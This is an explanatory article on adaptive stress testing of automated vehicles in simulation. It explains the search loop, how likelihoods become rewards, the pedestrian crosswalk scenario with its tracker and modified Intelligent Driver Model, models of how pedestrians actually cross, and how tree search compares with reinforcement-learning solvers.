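# Adaptive stress testing of automated vehicles in pedestrian and traffic scenarios

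## How adaptive stress testing searches for a car's likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding failures of automated systems in simulation. A search algorithm controls things that would otherwise vary at random, such as a pedestrian's pace or the error in a sensor reading. It looks for the most likely sequence of these variations that ends in a failure, which for a car usually means a collision. Engineers can then study the failure and fix the system before it carries anyone. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, where they used it to test prototype software for preventing collisions between aircraft. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) extended it to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, first presented at a conference in 2018. They searched for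 collisions at a pedestrian crosswalk.

### The driving stack and the simulator

The software that drives an automated car has traditionally been a chain of modules called a driving stack. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe the classical order in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Cameras, radar, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) and other sensors collect raw data, and a localisation layer compares the data with a map to work out where the car is. Perception then detects and classifies objects and estimates the positions and speeds of other road users. Within perception, a tracker combines successive detections of one object into a running estimate of its motion. Prediction forecasts the paths of the other road users over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

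Each module uses the output of earlier ones, so an early mistake can cause errors in later modules. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, which leads to a wrong path and potentially a collision. Object detection typically passes on only a box and a label, so later modules have little information for detecting the mistake. Some manufacturers have begun to replace the separate modules with a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez date this shift to 2024 and 2025.

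AST can in principle test either design because it treats the system under test as a black box. That system is the software the tester is trying to make fail, whether a complete stack or one part of it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) defines a black box as a system whose inner model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly.

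The crosswalk simulator of Koren and colleagues advances in small time steps. In each step, the pedestrians move first, each according to an acceleration set for that step. Simulated sensors then measure each pedestrian's position and velocity with some added error, and a tracker smooths the measurements. The driving model chooses the car's acceleration from the smoothed values, and the simulator moves the car.

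The pedestrian's actions and the sensor errors are the two things in that cycle that the rest does not determine. They are called disturbances, a term for anything in the simulation that the search may change at each time step. An overview by the Stanford AI Lab lists the behaviour of other road users, sensor noise and the weather. A disturbance model gives the likelihood of each value a disturbance can take. Researchers base this model on expert judgement or fit it to recorded data, and everything AST reports about likelihood depends on it.

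### Why random simulation rarely finds a crash

The simplest way to use such a simulator is to draw disturbances at random from the disturbance model, run the scene many times and count the crashes. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, is difficult to use for cars because crashes are rare. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, estimate that a car as safe as a human driver would have about one fatality per 100 million miles. Showing by driving alone that a car is this safe would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Simulated miles cost less than real ones, but most are also uneventful.

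Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the commercial software of an automated truck as another vehicle cut in ahead of it. In 2,000 runs with random errors in the truck's perception of that vehicle's position, which took 26 hours, the truck never collided. These runs revealed no fault to repair and gave only weak assurance, since zero collisions in 2,000 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one in 670. An AST search that had first trained on 1,000 runs of the same scene then caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. That percentage measures how well the search works, not how often the truck would crash on a road, because the search chose the errors to cause crashes.

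Crashes are rare, and they are even harder to find because each usually requires a sequence of disturbances. If the simulator offered only ten choices per step, a fifty-step scene could unfold in 10⁵⁰ ways. Random sampling also doesn't use earlier runs to guide later ones, so a run in which the car misses a pedestrian by ten centimetres has no influence on the next.

No car on a public road can be safe from every possible crash, so the search cannot judge a car by whether any crash exists. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, leaving no time to respond. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) states that a single road user cannot guarantee absolute safety by its own behaviour, and that trying to avoid every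 situation in which others might hit it is neither possible nor meaningful. The international rules that UN News (2026) describes do not require absolute safety either. They require that an automated driving system pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human.

A search that accepts any crash, which Corso and colleagues call falsification, will tend to return freak cases. They distinguish it from two harder tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the total probability of failure. Falsification still suits aviation, where tolerance for risk is lowest. For a car in a city, as Anthony Corso put it in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash". AST therefore looks for the most likely failure. Ranking crashes by likelihood moves the suicidal pedestrian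 and the last-second swerve down the list, although a fairly likely crash can still be the other party's fault.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give two reasons for seeking the likeliest failure. It shows one way the system can fail, and its likelihood sets an upper limit on that of any other failure. This limit applies only to individual sequences of disturbances, and many less likely sequences can add up to a larger risk. It also holds only if the search has found the likeliest failure overall, and they acknowledge that AST can settle on a local optimum and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scene.

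### The search loop

The algorithm that chooses the disturbances is the solver. It needs very little from the simulator, only three functions:

- *Initialise* puts the simulator back to the starting scene.
- *Step* takes a disturbance from the solver, lets the system under test respond, and moves the scene on by one time step. It returns how likely that step was and whether a failure has occurred.
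- *IsTerminal* checks for the end. It returns true if a failure has occurred or if the run has reached its time limit, which the literature calls the horizon.

A run begins with a call to *Initialise*. The solver picks a first disturbance, for instance a pedestrian who speeds up slightly while the sensors place her twenty centimetres too far from the kerb. *Step* applies the disturbance, the car reacts to its sensor readings, and the simulator returns the disturbance's likelihood and reports that nobody has been hit. A reward function turns this output into a number, and the solver picks the next disturbance. The cycle repeats until *IsTerminal* returns true. Over many runs, the solver uses tree search or reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) to increasingly favour disturbances that have led to high total rewards, then returns the best sequence it has found.

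This loop does not require the source code of the driving software, which is a large practical advantage when a supplier will not share it or when it contains neural networks that nobody can analyse line by line. But a black-box search that ends without a crash does not prove that no crash is possible, because the solver may have missed one. Formal verification can sometimes prove that no failure exists by reasoning over a mathematical model of the system's internals, but it struggles with systems as large as a driving stack.

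### From likelihoods to rewards

Write *s*ₜ for the state of the simulated scene at step *t*, *x*ₜ for the disturbance that the solver applies there, and *E* for the set of failure states, such as all those in which the car touches a pedestrian. The disturbance model gives each disturbance a likelihood *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ). For a run of *n* steps, Lee and colleagues state the objective as follows:

maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ₋₁ | *s*ₙ₋₁), subject to *s*ₙ ∈ *E*

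Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps assumes that the disturbances are independent from one step to the next. A sensor error with probability 0.1 that lasts for ten steps is therefore treated as ten independent errors, with a joint probability of one in ten billion, even if real sensor errors tend to persist. With such a disturbance model, AST can rank persistent faults as far less likely than they are.

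AST recasts the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of decisions under uncertainty. The process has states, actions, a reward for each move, and a rule that gives the next state. Its defining property is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. In AST the solver makes the decisions, whereas researchers who apply this model to driving usually give that role to the car. The solver's actions are the disturbances, and the car is part of the environment that responds to them.

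Algorithms for these processes maximise a sum of rewards, whereas the objective above is a product under a condition. The reward function bridges the two. Its general form has three cases:

- If the run ends in a failure, the final reward is 0.
- If time runs out without a failure, the final reward is −*α* − *βd*, where *α* is a large penalty, *d* is a measure of how far the run was from a failure, and *β* is a weight.
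- At every earlier step, the reward is log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), the logarithm of the likelihood of the disturbance.

The third case works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms (log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*). Adding up a run's step rewards therefore gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. A logarithm always rises when its argument rises, so the sequence with the largest sum is also the most probable. Three invented runs of three steps each illustrate the arithmetic, using natural logarithms and a penalty of 10,000 and leaving out the distance term.

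| Run | Likelihood of each step | Product | Sum of logarithms | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.010 | −4.61 | Crash | −4.61 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.027 | −3.61 | Crash | −3.61 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.32 | No crash | −10,000.32 |

Run C is by far the most likely run, but it ranks last because it contains no failure. Run B ranks above run A because B's disturbances are jointly more likely. The total reward reflects this joint likelihood only if every step counts in full, so Lee and colleagues set the discount factor, which can shrink later rewards, to exactly 1.

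If the penalty is too small, an uneventful run can outscore an unlikely crash, and the solver learns not to interfere with the car. Warner and colleagues, whose reward has the same three cases, varied the penalty in training runs of 300 episodes. The truck collided in 45% of episodes with a penalty of 500 and in 96% with a penalty of 10,000, but the average log-probability fell from about −2,465 to −5,360, so the additional crashes came with less believable errors. Results for penalties in between did not follow a smooth trend, and the team had only enough computing time for a small sweep.

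The distance term is optional, but it often makes the search much faster. Without it, all safe runs get nearly the same bad score, so the scores don't distinguish a near miss from a run in which the pedestrian never left the pavement. Many teams also adjust the step reward. In their crosswalk scenario, Koren and colleagues replaced the log-probability with a score based on how far each disturbance was from its expected value.

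### Replaying a run when the state is hidden

The Markov form assumes that the solver has access to the state of the scene, which is often not the case. The aircraft software that Lee and colleagues tested was a compiled program that kept internal memory between calls, with no way to read it. A commercial driving stack can pose the same problem, and even a cooperative supplier may find it laborious to collect the internal state of dozens of components.

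AST gets round this by having the solver fix every random element in the simulator, so that the same starting scene and the same disturbances always lead to the same state. The solver can therefore identify the state *s*ₜ by the list of disturbances so far, *x*₀ to *x*ₜ₋₁, without access to the state's contents. To return to step 40 of an earlier run, it calls *Initialise* and feeds in the same forty disturbances again.

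The solver can also control the disturbances indirectly, through the simulator's random seed. A seed is the starting value from which a computer produces "random" numbers, and the same seed always yields the same numbers. In the version that Lee and colleagues built for hidden states, the solver picks a seed at each step, the simulator uses it to draw the disturbance, and the list of seeds identifies the state. The tester then only needs to be able to set the simulator's seed.

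Returning to a late state by replay means simulating everything before it again, which is fast in a simple simulator and slow in a detailed one. Different histories may also lead to the same situation on the road, but a solver that identifies states only by their histories will treat these as separate states and learn about each from scratch. Replay fails if there is any randomness the solver doesn't control, as can happen when separate programs exchange messages with varying delays. When replay works, engineers receive the failure as a list of disturbances or seeds that they can run again to watch the same crash step by step.

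## Pedestrian motion and sensor noise as disturbances at a crosswalk

Koren and colleagues set their 2018 test at one neighbourhood crosswalk and kept the scene as simple as they could for teaching purposes. The result depends on the numbers they chose for each part of the scene, from the pedestrian's starting position to the formula that controls the car.

### The road and the starting positions

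The road has one lane in each direction, no other traffic, and a marked crosswalk sized to California regulations. The car approaches at the speed limit of 25 miles per hour (11.17 m/s). In their 2020 description of the same scene, Koren and colleagues start the car 35 m from the crosswalk, a little over three seconds away at that speed.

Write *x* for positions along the road, in the car's direction of travel, and *y* for positions across it. Both are zero where the crosswalk meets the middle of the car's lane. The 2018 test has three starting configurations:

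- One pedestrian starts at *y* = −2 m, just off the near edge of the road.
- One pedestrian starts at *y* = −4 m, further back on the same side.
- Two pedestrians start on opposite sides, at *y* = −2 m and *y* = 5 m, and walk towards each other.

All the pedestrians are already walking straight across when the run begins. A year later, *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) replaced the fixed starting conditions with ranges. Its pedestrian starts 2 to 6 m from the middle of the lane at 0 to 2 m/s, and its car starts 26 to 44 m away at 8.3 to 14.0 m/s.

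### Six numbers per pedestrian

In each time step, the solver chooses six numbers for each pedestrian. Two are the pedestrian's accelerations along and across the road. The other four are errors that the simulator adds to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity in those two directions.

The disturbance model is a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero for all six numbers, so on average the pedestrian holds course and the sensors read correctly. The six numbers vary independently, each with its own variance.

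| Disturbance | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration along the road | 0.1 | 0.32 m/s² |
| Acceleration across the road | 0.01 | 0.10 m/s² |
| Error in measured velocity (two directions) | 0.1 | 0.32 m/s |
| Error in measured position (two directions) | 0.1 | 0.32 m |

The 2018 paper labels the two acceleration variances "longitudinal" and "lateral". DRL-AST's *Tutorial*, a guide to the published code for the test, assigns the larger variance to movement along the road. The test therefore treats a pedestrian who veers towards the car as more likely than one who changes pace by the same amount while crossing.

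The spreads are very narrow for a human pedestrian. The published code uses runs of 50 steps, each 0.1 seconds long. Over such a run, independent accelerations with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² largely cancel, and they typically change the crossing speed by 0.1 × 0.1 × √50, or about 0.07 m/s. The typical pedestrian in this model therefore crosses at an almost constant speed and ends up within about 20 cm of where a constant speed would lead.

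The code also limits the solver to accelerations between −1 and 1 m/s² and measurement errors between 0 and 1, so the errors are never negative. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) used the same limits. A positive position error makes a pedestrian seem further from the approaching car and closer to the far side of the road. The shift across the road helps the car when someone steps off the near kerb, because the person seems to enter the road early. It can delay the car's response only to someone coming from the far kerb, who seems to be still on the pavement. With these limits, the search cannot test the more obvious fault of a sensor that places a person on the near side too far back.

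### The tracker

The car's measurements go through an alpha-beta tracker, one of the simplest kinds. It keeps an estimate of each pedestrian's position and velocity and updates both at every step:

1. It predicts the new position by assuming that the pedestrian has kept the estimated velocity for one time step.
2. It subtracts this prediction from the measured position. The difference is the residual, *r*.
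3. It adds *α* × *r* to the predicted position.
4. It adds (*β*/Δ*t*) × *r* to the estimated velocity, where Δ*t* is the length of the time step.

Koren and colleagues set *α* to 0.85 and *β* to 0.005. Suppose the tracker has a pedestrian at *y* = −1.60 m, moving at 1.4 m/s. It predicts −1.46 m for the next step. If the pedestrian is there but the sensor reads −1.16 m, the residual is 0.30 m. The new position estimate is −1.46 + 0.85 × 0.30, or about −1.21 m, and the new velocity estimate is 1.4 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.415 m/s. So 85% of the sensor error enters the position estimate, while the velocity estimate changes by only about 1%.

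The velocity estimate is also slow to follow real changes of speed. If a pedestrian suddenly speeds up and keeps the new pace, the estimate closes only about a quarter of the gap in five seconds, the whole length of a run. The position estimate stays within a few centimetres because the large *α* keeps correcting it.

The tracker in the DRL-AST code uses the measured positions but not the measured velocities, so the two velocity noise terms among the six disturbances have no effect on the car's behavior. Nonzero values for these terms still reduce the likelihood of a run, so the solver does best to learn to leave them at zero.

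### The driving model

The system under test is a modified Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The original IDM is a formula for following traffic in a lane, and it sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Koren and colleagues adapted it by treating the closest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. A person who is crossing hardly moves along the road, so the automated car brakes to a halt before the crosswalk, much as it would behind a stopped car.

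With the parameters in the published code, the acceleration in m/s² is

*a* = 3 × [1 − (*v*/11.17)⁴ − (*d*/*s*)²], where *d* = 4 + 1.5*v* + *v*(*v* − *u*)/4.9

Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* is the pedestrian's estimated speed along the road, *s* is the estimated gap and *d* is the target gap. At 11.17 m/s with a pedestrian crossing at right angles, *d* is about 46 m. Any pedestrian who enters the road at a gap of 15 m therefore triggers the code's maximum braking, 9 m/s², which stops the car in about 7 m.

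The model's weakness is that it responds only to pedestrians "in the road", which the code defines as an estimated *y* between −1.5 and 4.5 m. If a pedestrian is outside that band, the car ignores them and holds or regains its desired speed. Koren and colleagues state that this model is unsafe because people can come quickly from the kerb before it reacts. They wanted to show that AST could provoke bad driving, and a model with a known flaw let them check that the search would find it.

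The flaw makes the outcome sensitive to walking speed, which differs between the published descriptions. The 2018 paper lists 1.4 m/s in its starting configurations and 1.5 m/s in its text, while the 2020 description and the code use 1.0 m/s. At 1.0 m/s, a pedestrian who starts at *y* = −4 m and never deviates reaches the −1.5 m line after 2.5 seconds, when the car is 7 m from the crosswalk. Full braking is then too late, since the code counts a collision whenever the pedestrian is within 2.5 m of the car's position along the road and 1.4 m across it. At 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian reaches the line after 1.8 seconds, when the car is still 15 m away, and the car stops well clear. Koren and colleagues report that this start leads to a collision with almost no disturbance, which fits the slower speed. The most likely failure is therefore either an ordinary walk across the road or an unusual swerve,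 depending on a starting speed that the search doesn't control.

### The reward

The 2018 reward has the three cases of the general formula, with specific numbers filled in:

- A collision scores 0.
- A run that reaches the time limit without one scores −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance in metres between the pedestrian and the car.
- Every other step scores −log(1 + *M*), where *M* is the Mahalanobis distance of the disturbance.

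The Mahalanobis distance *M* measures how far a disturbance lies from its expected value, in units of its normal spread. For a zero mean and independent components, it is the square root of the sum of each component squared and divided by its variance. For example, suppose that in one step the pedestrian accelerates by 0.2 m/s² along the road and 0.1 m/s² across it, while sensor noise shifts their measured position by 0.3 m in one direction. The sum is 0.04/0.1 + 0.01/0.01 + 0.09/0.1 = 2.3, so *M* is about 1.5 and the step's score is about −0.92.

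Under these numbers, a collision always scores higher than a safe run. Even fifty steps with *M* = 5, each a very unusual disturbance, subtract only about 90 points in total, while running out of time subtracts at least 10,000. The per-step score therefore matters mainly for ranking collisions.

### Whether the score ranks collisions by likelihood

Koren and colleagues call the Mahalanobis distance, *M*, a proxy for the probability of a disturbance. It is a good proxy within a single step, because the logarithm of the Gaussian density is −*M*²/2 plus a constant, so a larger *M* always means a less likely disturbance. But AST adds up scores over a run, and two scores that rank disturbances the same way at each step can rank whole runs differently.

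Two short sequences show this. In the first, the solver applies a disturbance with *M* = 1 in each of two steps. In the second, it applies one with *M* = 2 and then none. The constant is the same for both, so it cancels.

| Score per step | *M* = 1, then *M* = 1 | *M* = 2, then *M* = 0 | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −*M*²/2 (Gaussian log-density) | −1 | −2 | Two small disturbances |
| −log(1 + *M*) (2018 reward) | −1.39 | −1.10 | One large disturbance |
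| −*M* (2019 variant) | −2 | −2 | Tie |

The first sequence is about 2.7 times as likely as the second under the team's disturbance model, but the 2018 reward ranks the second higher. The rankings differ because the Gaussian penalizes each additional unit of *M* more than the one before, which favors spreading a disturbance over many steps, while the logarithm penalizes each additional unit less than the one before, which favors concentrating the disturbance in a single step.

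The 2018 reward can rank disturbances in the opposite order from their Gaussian likelihood. A pedestrian can gain 0.1 m/s of crossing speed by accelerating at 1 m/s² for one step (*M* = 10) or at 0.1 m/s² for ten steps (*M* = 1 each). The Gaussian log-density is −50 for the one-step change and −5 for the ten-step change, which makes the ten-step change more likely by a factor of e⁴⁵. The 2018 reward favors the one-step change, giving it −2.4 and the ten-step change −6.9.

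Koren and Kochenderfer switched to −*M* in 2019, with penalties ten times larger for running out of time. Corso, Du and colleagues also used −*M*, as does AST Toolbox's later *Source code for ast_toolbox.rewards.example_av_reward*. Using −*M* removes the bias towards jolts but still treats the jolt and the gradual change as equally likely.

Each of these scores corresponds to a probability model other than the stated one. Exponentiating −log(1 + *M*) gives a weight of 1/(1 + *M*), which makes a disturbance with *M* = 10 only 11 times less likely than no disturbance. Under the Gaussian, it is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely. A search that maximised the 2018 reward perfectly would return the most likely collision under a model in which sudden extreme movements and sensor readings are fairly common. That model may even be closer to a real street than the Gaussian one, but the team did not choose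 the score for that reason.

The 2018 reward also favours sparse sensor noise, with most errors at exactly zero, which is what Koren and colleagues expected in a likely collision. An error with *M* = 0.1 in each of fifty steps has a total penalty of 0.25 under the Gaussian but 4.8 under the 2018 reward, which is more than that reward's penalty for a single error with *M* = 5. A solver that leaves a little noise everywhere, as tree search did in this test, therefore looks worse than it would under the stated Gaussian model.

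In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren and colleagues recommend a step reward proportional to the log-probability but use the Mahalanobis distance in their crosswalk example. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, also give a theoretical reward based on log-probability but replace it with −*M* in practice. Using half the squared distance instead would rank runs of equal length by their Gaussian probability, with no extra computation. Comparing runs of different lengths also requires the log-probability's constant term, which is added at every step.

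The length of the time step matters too. In the hardest of their three 2020 scenarios, Koren and Kochenderfer halved it to 0.05 seconds and doubled the number of steps. If the variances stay the same, a given change of speed then takes twice as many steps at the same acceleration, which doubles its penalty under all three scores. A shorter time step would therefore make the simulated pedestrian's speed vary less.

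### How people actually cross

Even a correct score would only rank collisions according to the underlying pedestrian model, in which the pedestrian walks straight ahead and never reacts to the car. Koren and colleagues note that the real distribution could depend on the positions of the pedestrian and the car, and on the pedestrian's attitude and attention. They left a more realistic model to future work.

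*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) lists ten behaviours that earlier studies measured at real or simulated crossings. Before stepping out, people hesitate and assess the traffic, and they accept shorter gaps the longer they have waited. They are more willing to cross when the car will take longer to arrive. In some studies, they are also more willing to cross in front of a faster car with the same arrival time, perhaps because it is further away. Once in the road, they may return to the kerb, run forward or step back. In heavy traffic, they often cross lane by lane.

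The Gaussian model makes most of these almost impossible. For example, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb might set off at 1.2 m/s, the walking speed that Wang and colleagues use. Reaching that speed at the code's maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² takes twelve steps, each with *M* = 10, which gives a Gaussian log-density of −600 relative to standing still. Even if the pedestrian took the full five seconds to reach walking pace, the figure would be −144. The model therefore gives almost no probability to one of the most ordinary events at a crosswalk, and a car that ignores people at the kerb is least prepared for that event. The random starting speeds of the 2019 version don't solve this, since a pedestrian who starts at a standstill tends to stay still.

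Wang and colleagues model movement as a series of decisions instead. Every 0.3 seconds, their simulated pedestrian chooses to stop, walk, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s, and a change of action takes effect after an average delay of 0.35 seconds. The pedestrian receives only noisy estimates of the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane. The team trained the model by reinforcement learning in CARLA, a detailed city-traffic simulator, with rewards for crossing quickly and penalties for collisions, near misses and effort. All ten behaviours appeared, including hesitation. In 6,000 simulated crossings, the odds of hesitating rose almost twelvefold with each step from light to medium to heavy traffic.

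Such a model is useful for AST because it gives each action a probability that depends on the approaching car. Running into the path of a car that is two seconds away could then count as much less likely than running across an empty road. The search could also treat the reaction delay or a misjudged distance as a disturbance. However, Wang and colleagues trained the model to maximise a reward they had designed, and they checked mostly that its behaviour changed in the same direction as people's. A ranking of rare collisions would therefore depend on probabilities that are not measured frequencies.

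Such frequencies are hard to obtain from recorded data. Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, studied 137 adults who crossed in front of the vehicles that recorded nuScenes, a public driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. People tended to slow down when the vehicle was closing in fast, and to speed up when it grew quickly in their field of view or posed a risk from ahead. A model with these factors correctly predicted whether someone would speed up or slow down in 58% of cases, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common response. The study supports the view that pedestrians respond to the car, but it is far too small to estimate from it how often they make the rare moves that lead to a crash. Its one-second time steps may also have smoothed out fast reactions.

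People also make systematic errors that zero-mean noise in the car's sensors cannot represent. *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians' visual time-to-collision estimation* reports that pedestrians judge an accelerating car as if its speed were constant, so they overestimate how much time they have. The modified IDM accelerates the car whenever it detects nobody in the road. If the car is 35 m away at 8.3 m/s, the slowest start in the 2019 version, a pedestrian who assumes constant speed expects it in 4.2 seconds, but under the model's formula it arrives in about 3.4 seconds. A search that included this misjudgement might find likely collisions that require no unusual pedestrian behaviour or sensor noise.

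Other recent work uses reactive pedestrians to generate dangerous scenes. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (2026) simulates pedestrians with COMMOTIONS, a model of human perception and decision-making whose parameters vary between individuals. The model's developers had found that it matched the outcomes of encounters between human drivers and pedestrians in a linked simulator. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) reports that pedestrians gave way more often when the vehicle was closer or faster, across more than 198,000 simulated encounters at eight intersections.

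One reason to keep unreactive pedestrians in some tests is that a pedestrian who jumps back can prevent a collision even when the car brakes far too late, so a search that counts only collisions would miss the fault. Tests with reactive pedestrians would also need to count near misses or late braking as failures. Tests with unreactive pedestrians can reveal the fault, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is to hurt anyone.

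## Tree search and reinforcement learning as search methods

Any algorithm that can choose disturbances step by step and learn from the total reward can serve as the solver. In 2018, Koren and colleagues tested two solvers on their crosswalk scenario. They took Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) from the earlier aircraft work on AST and added deep reinforcement learning (DRL). Much of the difference between the two solvers' results comes from the very different ways they generate a pedestrian's next move.

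### Tree search over random seeds

MCTS builds a tree of disturbance sequences. In the crosswalk scenario, as in the earlier aircraft tests, it controlled the disturbances through random seeds, so each branch of the tree is a seed and each node represents the sequence of seeds that leads to it.

In the version that Lee and colleagues describe, the solver repeats this cycle many times:

1. It starts from the initial scene and follows branches that are already in the tree. At each point it takes the seed with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(log *N*/*n*). Here *Q* is the average reward that earlier runs collected from that point on after using the seed, *n* is the number of those runs, *N* is the number of runs that have passed through the point, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours seeds that have scored well, and the second favours seeds that the solver has rarely tried.
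2. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point.
3. From there it draws seeds at random until the run ends. This part is called a rollout.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates *Q* and the counts along the branch.

Basic MCTS tries every option at a point before repeating any, which is impractical with billions of seeds. Progressive widening avoids this by allowing a new seed only while the number already tried is below *kN*^*α*, where *N* is the number of visits to that point. With *k* and *α* both at 0.5, the values Koren and Kochenderfer used in 2020, a point has about five seeds after 100 visits and about fifty after 10,000. Double progressive widening, used in the crosswalk scenario, also limits how many next states can follow each seed, but a seed always leads to the same next state, so only the first limit matters.

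Many crashes happen during rollouts, which the tree does not store. Lee and colleagues therefore keep a separate record of the best run so far.

### A network that outputs a distribution

The 2018 DRL solver uses a neural network instead of a tree. At each step, the network takes in each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution for each of the six numbers in the disturbance. The solver then samples the disturbance from these distributions. Training also adjusts their spread, which is the same in every state.

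To train the network, the solver collects a batch of simulated experience and estimates whether each disturbance led to a higher total reward than the network would normally achieve from that state. It then changes the network's weights to make the better disturbances more likely. Koren and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the output distribution can move in one update, because a large step based on a noisy estimate can ruin a working network.

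Their training used a discount factor of 0.99, although AST's objective calls for 1. At 0.99, a penalty at step 50 counts about 61% as much as one at the start, and a penalty at step 100 counts about 37% as much. Training therefore somewhat favors postponing unlikely disturbances.

The network also has information that tree search lacks, so it can learn that a pedestrian two metres from the car's path should turn towards it. Tree search has only its lists of seeds, so the 2018 test compares two algorithms with unequal access to the simulator.

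### The 2018 results

Both solvers found collisions in all three starting configurations. Rewards closer to zero mean smaller disturbances.

| Starting configuration | MCTS calls | MCTS reward | MCTS reward without sensor noise | DRL calls | DRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian at −2 m | 4.91 × 10⁸ | −131 | −71 | 8 × 10⁵ | −62 |
| One pedestrian at −4 m | 1.85 × 10⁶ | −38 | −15 | 8 × 10⁵ | −1.7 |
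| Two pedestrians at −2 m and 5 m | 1.61 × 10⁹ | −161 | −104 | 1 × 10⁶ | −52 |

A call is one use of the simulator's *Step* function. Koren and colleagues counted calls because they had written the two solvers separately, so running times would have depended on the code as much as on the method.

In the first configuration, both solvers send the pedestrian into the road and then towards the car. The tree search pedestrian nearly stops before turning sharply left into the car, while the DRL pedestrian follows a smoother curve that needs less acceleration. In the second configuration, the pedestrian departs very little from an ordinary walk, because walking normally from that starting point already ends in a collision.

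The paths found by DRL and MCTS differ most with two pedestrians. The car hits the pedestrian from the far side, who moves much like the pedestrian in the first configuration. Under DRL, the other pedestrian turns slightly to the right at the start and then holds a steady course. Under MCTS, that pedestrian holds course for a while and then accelerates sharply towards the far side, which adds to the penalty.

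This wasted movement comes from the seeds. One seed fixes all twelve numbers for the two pedestrians, so the solver cannot keep a good move for one pedestrian while changing the other's. If one seed in ten suits the first pedestrian and one in ten suits the second, only about one in a hundred suits both. Seed 5,001 can also give a completely different disturbance from seed 5,000, so the solver cannot improve a good disturbance by adjusting it slightly.

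The same coupling explains the sensor noise. The most likely collisions at this crosswalk need almost no noise, and a network can learn to output means near zero with a narrow spread. Tree search can only draw a suitable seed by chance. If the generator follows the disturbance model, about one seed in 25,000 puts all four of one pedestrian's measurement errors within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero. The solver would need such a seed at every step, and each seed would also have to produce the right accelerations.

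The 2018 reward penalises even tiny errors when they persist, and a tree search run could last 100 steps. Koren and colleagues describe the leftover errors as very small, but the rewards imply larger ones. A typical random draw of six numbers scores about −1.2, so 100 random steps would total roughly −120, close to the −131 that tree search achieved in the first configuration. With two pedestrians, random steps would total about −147, and tree search scored −161. Tree search found collisions, but the disturbances that led to them were hardly more likely than random ones. Errors of this size would also be penalised heavily under the Gaussian score.

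Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search rewards with the noise set to zero. This removed most of the gap between tree search and DRL in the first configuration (−71 for tree search against −62 for DRL), but only about half of it with two pedestrians (−104 against −52). DRL therefore also found better pedestrian movements, and its advantage was larger when the seeds coupled the movements of two pedestrians.

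### Whether DRL needed less than 1% of the calls

Koren and colleagues state that DRL reached its solutions with less than 1% of the simulator calls that MCTS required. Their table supports this for the first configuration (0.16%) and the third (0.06%), but in the second, DRL used 43% as many calls as MCTS.

Each tree search figure also represents the calls made in 100 searches. Koren and colleagues averaged the calls over 100 runs and multiplied the average by 100 to represent the number of calls needed for confidence in the result. They did not multiply the DRL figures, although DRL training also depends on random draws and can end differently each time.

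| Starting configuration | MCTS calls per run | DRL calls | DRL calls relative to one MCTS run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian at −2 m | 4.91 million | 0.8 million | 16% |
| One pedestrian at −4 m | 18,500 | 0.8 million | 43 times as many |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million | 6% |

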